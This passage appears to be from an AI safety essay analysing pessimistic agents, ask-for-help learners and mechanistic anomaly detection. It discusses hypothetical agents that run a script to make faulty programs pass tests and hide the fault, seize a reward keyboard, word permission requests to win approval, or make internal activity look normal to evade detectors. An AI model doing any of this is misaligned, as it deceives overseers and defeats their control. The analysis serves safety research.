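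Cohen and Hutter prove a related result, which they call the merging of top opinions (Lemma 3). Let P be the true probabilities of what the agent will observe, and let Q be the probabilities given by one of its top models. The distance d(P, Q) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any future event. The lemma states that, with probability 1,

max d(P, Q) → 0, where the maximum is over the agent's top models.

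Roughly, every model either comes to match the truth in its predictions about the future or loses its weight, so all the top models eventually make the same predictions. This holds for any level of pessimism β below 1.

However, the lemma covers only the future that the agent's own behaviour brings about. Two models can agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about what would follow an action the agent never takes. This is how a model in which reward stops after an unprecedented event can keep its weight in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. The lemma therefore doesn't show that uncertainty about untried actions disappears. To remove that uncertainty, the agent has to generalize from other evidence, as it did when it read the documentation.

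Cohen and Hutter expect a pessimistic agent to outperform its mentor, since they think a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real. This is their main reason for preferring it to an agent that only imitates its mentor. But "this compiler setting makes programs faster" and "this script makes faulty programs pass" are both patterns of this kind, and a pessimistic agent treats them alike. An agent that finds more ways to speed up programs than its mentor will probably find more evasions too.

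### Sure of the outcome, unsure of approval

An agent that knows exactly what an action will do may still not know whether its designers would approve. If R is the reward and O is the outcome, a standard identity in statistics separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | O]) + E[Var(R | O)].

Var(E[R | O]) comes from not knowing the consequences. E[Var(R | O)] is what would remain if the agent knew them.

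Suppose reward is equally likely to follow the tests or the programmer's satisfaction. If the script makes the tests pass, the reward is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the tests still fail, the reward is 0 either way.

| Chance that the script makes the tests pass | Variance from consequences | Variance from approval | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.38 |
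| 90% | 0.023 | 0.144 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.40 |

The agent in the bottom row understands the script perfectly, yet it is slightly less sure of its reward than the agent in the top row. If it were pessimistic, it would still have good reason to leave the script alone. Greater capability therefore makes pessimism a weaker restraint only if the agent also becomes sure what its reward depends on, or sure enough to ignore the alternatives.

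### The keyboard and the operators

In an appendix, Cohen and Hutter discuss the agent in Oxford that is unsure whether its reward follows a keyboard or its operators' satisfaction. Both hypotheses predict the same physical consequences if the agent seizes the keyboard, so only uncertainty about approval restrains it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of ordinary work | Value of seizing the keyboard |
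|---|---|---|---|
| Reward follows the keyboard | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Reward follows satisfaction | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

The keyboard hypothesis has more than 95 per cent of the weight, so a 95 per cent pessimistic agent ignores the other and seizes the keyboard. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent considers both. Its worst case for seizing the keyboard is 0.02, so it carries on working. An agent that averaged the two hypotheses would value the seizure at 0.96 and go ahead. Cohen and Hutter add that such an agent might also want to seize the keyboard to find out which hypothesis is right. They think this experiment would be very dangerous, because keeping control of the reward could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure.

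Further ordinary work would not change the weights, because the hypotheses make the same predictions about it. The agent's choice therefore depends on its initial weights. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, the keyboard hypothesis needs to be only five bits shorter to have 97 per cent of the total weight. If it were ten bits shorter, it would have 99.9 per cent, and the 99 per cent pessimistic agent would seize the keyboard too.

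Small accidents could also be evidence for the keyboard hypothesis. Suppose a satisfied operator mistypes a high score as a low one, and the agent sees both the slip and the low reward. The keyboard hypothesis predicts this reward exactly. If the satisfaction hypothesis allows for errors only 1 per cent of the time, one slip multiplies the odds against it by 100. A more complicated hypothesis, that reward follows the keyboard as long as the operators do the typing, would also fit the slip. It could still hold the agent back, but only if it has enough weight to be among the top models.

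Cohen and Hutter describe both their worrying argument, about the danger, and their reassuring one, about how pessimism averts it, as informal. They recommend demanding more rigour from the reassuring one. They offer the case as a plausible motivation for pessimism and say they have not settled the matter. That caution seems right, since the whole argument depends on how much weight the satisfaction hypothesis has.

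### Skill without the intended goal

A trained agent may never distinguish the intended goal from the one it learned. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. They trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

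These agents were small networks that couldn't express doubt or ask for help, so the experiments don't show whether a cautious agent would have noticed the ambiguity. But training several copies might not have revealed it, because if all the copies had learned to run to the end, they would have agreed with each other. Similarly, reward models trained on the same people's choices can all give higher scores to long answers.

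An experiment in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) bears on whether a language model's uncertainty reveals that it is following a wrong rule. The researchers trained two small language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a consistent but faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

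In one test of how firmly a model held to its answers, they repeated each question with a suggested answer and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. They scored this measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random faulty-rule case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The average on Mistral 7B v0.1 was 0.506, so the model's answers were about as stable when it followed the faulty rule as when it tried to be correct.

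This suggests that a model that has learned a wrong rule well will not necessarily be uncertain when it applies the rule. Earlier research on overconfident image classifiers and imitators supports the same conclusion. But the experiment is not a general test of whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, because the models had practised the faulty rule during training. Large models in 2026 may also be much better at detecting when they are likely to be wrong.

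### A better model of people

Capability may also help. A weak agent might hide a fault without knowing it, but one that can work out what the script does to the tests would know, and could probably work out that the programmer would object. If it wants to avoid what people object to, its restraint should become more reliable as its understanding improves.

This works only if the agent's objective gives weight to disapproval, including objections people would have if they knew what had happened. If it counted only objections people actually made, the agent could do equally well by keeping them ignorant. Suppose running the script is worth 0.90 before any penalty, and honest repair is worth 0.60. There is a 95 per cent chance that the programmer would object if she knew, and her objection subtracts 1 from the value of running the script.

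| What the agent's objective counts | 5% chance that she finds out | 1% chance that she finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the tests pass | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Objections she actually makes | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Objections she would make if she knew | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the agent counts only the objections she actually makes, understanding her habits lets it cut its chance of discovery from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, which makes the script more attractive. Its better model of people therefore makes the outcome slightly worse. If the agent also counts the objections she would make if she found out, it has no reason to hide anything and chooses honest repair.

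Designers can't easily teach the last of these objectives through reward alone. People can base rewards only on what they know, so an evasion that nobody notices earns the same reward as honest work. If the agent sees this happen, it has evidence that its reward does not depend on what people would think if they knew. Designers would have to give the agent some other reason to care about what people would think.

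### Conflict instead of surprise

Even an agent that can predict the outcome well could look for signs of trouble in its own concepts. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for cases where an agent moves beyond the picture of the world in which its goal made sense. For a year, "the tests pass" and "the program works" have been true of the same programs. If the agent runs the script on a faulty program, the tests will pass but the program won't work. An agent that tracked both descriptions would foresee this split, and more clearly the better it understood the script.

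The difficulty is that concepts often stop coinciding. An agent with 100 relevant concepts has 4,950 pairs of them. If one pair in 1,000 diverges for the first time on any given day, the agent will receive about five warnings a day. Designers could restrict the warnings to important concepts, such as corrections from a supervisor, but then they must know which concepts are important. The agent may also face a choice where every option leads to situations its concepts don't cover, such as advising a company on which of two radically new AI systems to deploy.

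A related idea is to detect conflict between an agent's motives. This suits an agent that works somewhat like a brain, assembling plans from familiar pieces and storing a predicted reward for each piece. The agent can't store a prediction for each complete plan, because nearly every complete plan is new. For example, someone who has often put on socks has never put on this particular sock in this room with this song in her head.

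The agent must combine the predictions for the pieces into a score for the whole plan. Suppose the evasion has three pieces: running the build script (0.6), getting the tests to pass (0.9) and hiding a fault from the programmer (−0.8). Their average is 0.23, so an agent that accepts any plan with a positive average will go ahead. An agent that scores a plan by its worst piece gives this one −0.8 and refuses. If the agent rejects every plan, it does nothing or asks a human.

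This is a promising reply to the third counterexample, because the agent can know exactly what the script will do and still object to it. But it works only if the agent recognizes "hiding a fault" as a piece of the plan. If the agent thinks of the plan only as running a script and passing the tests, the worst piece scores 0.6 and the plan isn't vetoed.

The agent's objection may also fade as it learns. Suppose that after each evasion, the agent moves its prediction for "hiding a fault" a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. If that reward is always 0.9, seven evasions raise the prediction from −0.8 to above zero. The veto would normally prevent those evasions, but the agent might still learn from running the script on faulty programs by accident or from seeing somebody else do it.

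A powerful search could also find harmful plans that no piece vetoes. If the agent's criteria wrongly accept one harmful plan in 100,000, a search through a million harmful plans will find about ten that pass. It is therefore safer to use vetoes to check ideas from a fairly trustworthy source than to search for plans that pass them.

An agent that wants a human's permission might phrase its question to get it. Designers could let the agent decide only whether to ask, and have a separate program send the human a record of the agent's reasoning. That would remove the agent's control over the wording, but the human would need good tools to understand the record.

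### Asking when the mentor has not been there

The learner that Plaut and colleagues designed to avoid catastrophe also ignores how well it can predict outcomes. It asks its mentor for help unless the mentor, when consulted in a similar enough situation, chose the action the learner is about to take. An agent that perfectly understood a new action would therefore still have to ask before taking it.

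The learner learns only from what its mentor does and never observes its reward. It therefore can't discover that reward depends on a keyboard, so it has nothing to gain from seizing one. This avoids a lot of trouble, but the learner aims to match its mentor, while Cohen and Hutter hope for an agent that does considerably better.

In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that this kind of learner can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor, even in a world where some mistakes are permanent. They explain why it needs help with an example in which one action leads to Heaven, where reward is high for ever, and another leads to Hell, where it is low for ever. An agent that can only learn by trying things cannot tell which is which.

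The proof divides the gap between the mentor's reward and the agent's into two parts. The first is the difference between how well the mentor would do in its own situations and in those the agent reaches. The second is the difference between what the mentor and the agent would do in the agent's situations. An agent that avoids irreversible mistakes keeps both parts small, so it stays safe and earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

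The guarantee requires both similarity between situations and a mentor policy simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues show why in the earlier paper with a world divided into many sections, each with its own safe action. Asking the mentor in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks in very few of them. In a typical version of their example, each wrong guess adds a risk of only about one in 40,000. But if the learner guesses wrongly half the time, its chance of surviving a million steps is only about four in a million, while the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

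Even then, the learner may keep asking for a very long time. If n numbers describe a situation and there are T steps in total, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of steps where the learner asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, for a million steps | Steps needed to reduce it to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
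| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data could improve them greatly. They acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, and nobody has built such a detector.

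They defend the similarity assumption with an example about X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, a description based on size alone violates the assumption, but a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. Similarly, a better description of the builds would have to place yesterday's safe build far from today's harmful one.

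This reply works better than pessimism about outcomes when an action is new but well understood. The mentor has probably never done anything like it, so even a fairly crude measure of distance might prompt a question. A crude measure would be much less useful for the build script, which the mentor runs every morning.

### Looking for an abnormal cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano set out in 2022, checks a model's internal activity for signs that a normal-looking output had an abnormal cause. It does not rely on the agent's own judgement of what is unfamiliar. For example, when a program passes its tests, the usual reason is that it works. A detector trained on the model's internal activity in such cases might flag when the model gets the tests to pass by some other route, however confident the model is that the route will succeed.

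Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, began testing it with quirky language models. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a simple detector scored an average AUROC of 0.95 at telling whether a model was answering as "Alice" or as "Bob". That is excellent, but each prompt began with one of two names, so the detector may have recognized the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

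Johnston and colleagues made this harder by introducing the 32 names. They trained their detectors on normal examples, which were easy questions with a few Alice-like names, and then tested them on hard questions with new names. The simple detector scored lower than before on most tasks, often much lower, which supports the suspicion about names. The table gives average scores across detectors for four tasks.

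| Task | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic for both models but were no better than chance on some other tasks. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Encouragingly, they did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, which is the kind of case the method is meant to catch. A typical detector for Mistral scored 0.84 in those cases and 0.81 when the two rules gave different answers.

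Llama is the more capable model, so its lower scores on the non-arithmetic tasks are a bad sign. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the results discouraging because Llama still followed the faulty rules while its internal states for the two kinds of prompt were closer together. If better models tend to do this, detection will become harder as they improve. But two models can't establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues had earlier found anomalies easier to detect in larger models. Llama had also learned some of the faulty rules less strongly, and the correct answers in the population task were all "true" on the easy questions and all "false" on the hard ones.

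Combining detectors may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the scores of some detectors that read the model's internal activity, so these detectors tended to fail together. Other detectors estimated how much the answer would change if parts of the network were altered. These were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had also found that more elaborate methods did not consistently beat those that used only internal activity.

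Detectors did better when they were also given a batch of unlabelled test cases. For Mistral, the best average score was 0.94 with such a batch and 0.85 without one. Johnston and colleagues compare using a batch to gradually reducing a fault that people can tolerate seeing repeatedly. A safeguard against catastrophe would have to work the first time, without a batch of earlier evasions to learn from.

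A model might also learn to make its internal activity look normal, particularly if developers trained it against the detector. Newer methods measure how far trusted examples can account for an output. They have had more success at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, including in some models trained to conceal them. But in these tests, someone had planted the backdoors. An agent that finds a loophole on its own may reason much as it does on legitimate tasks, in which case a detector would find little unusual activity.
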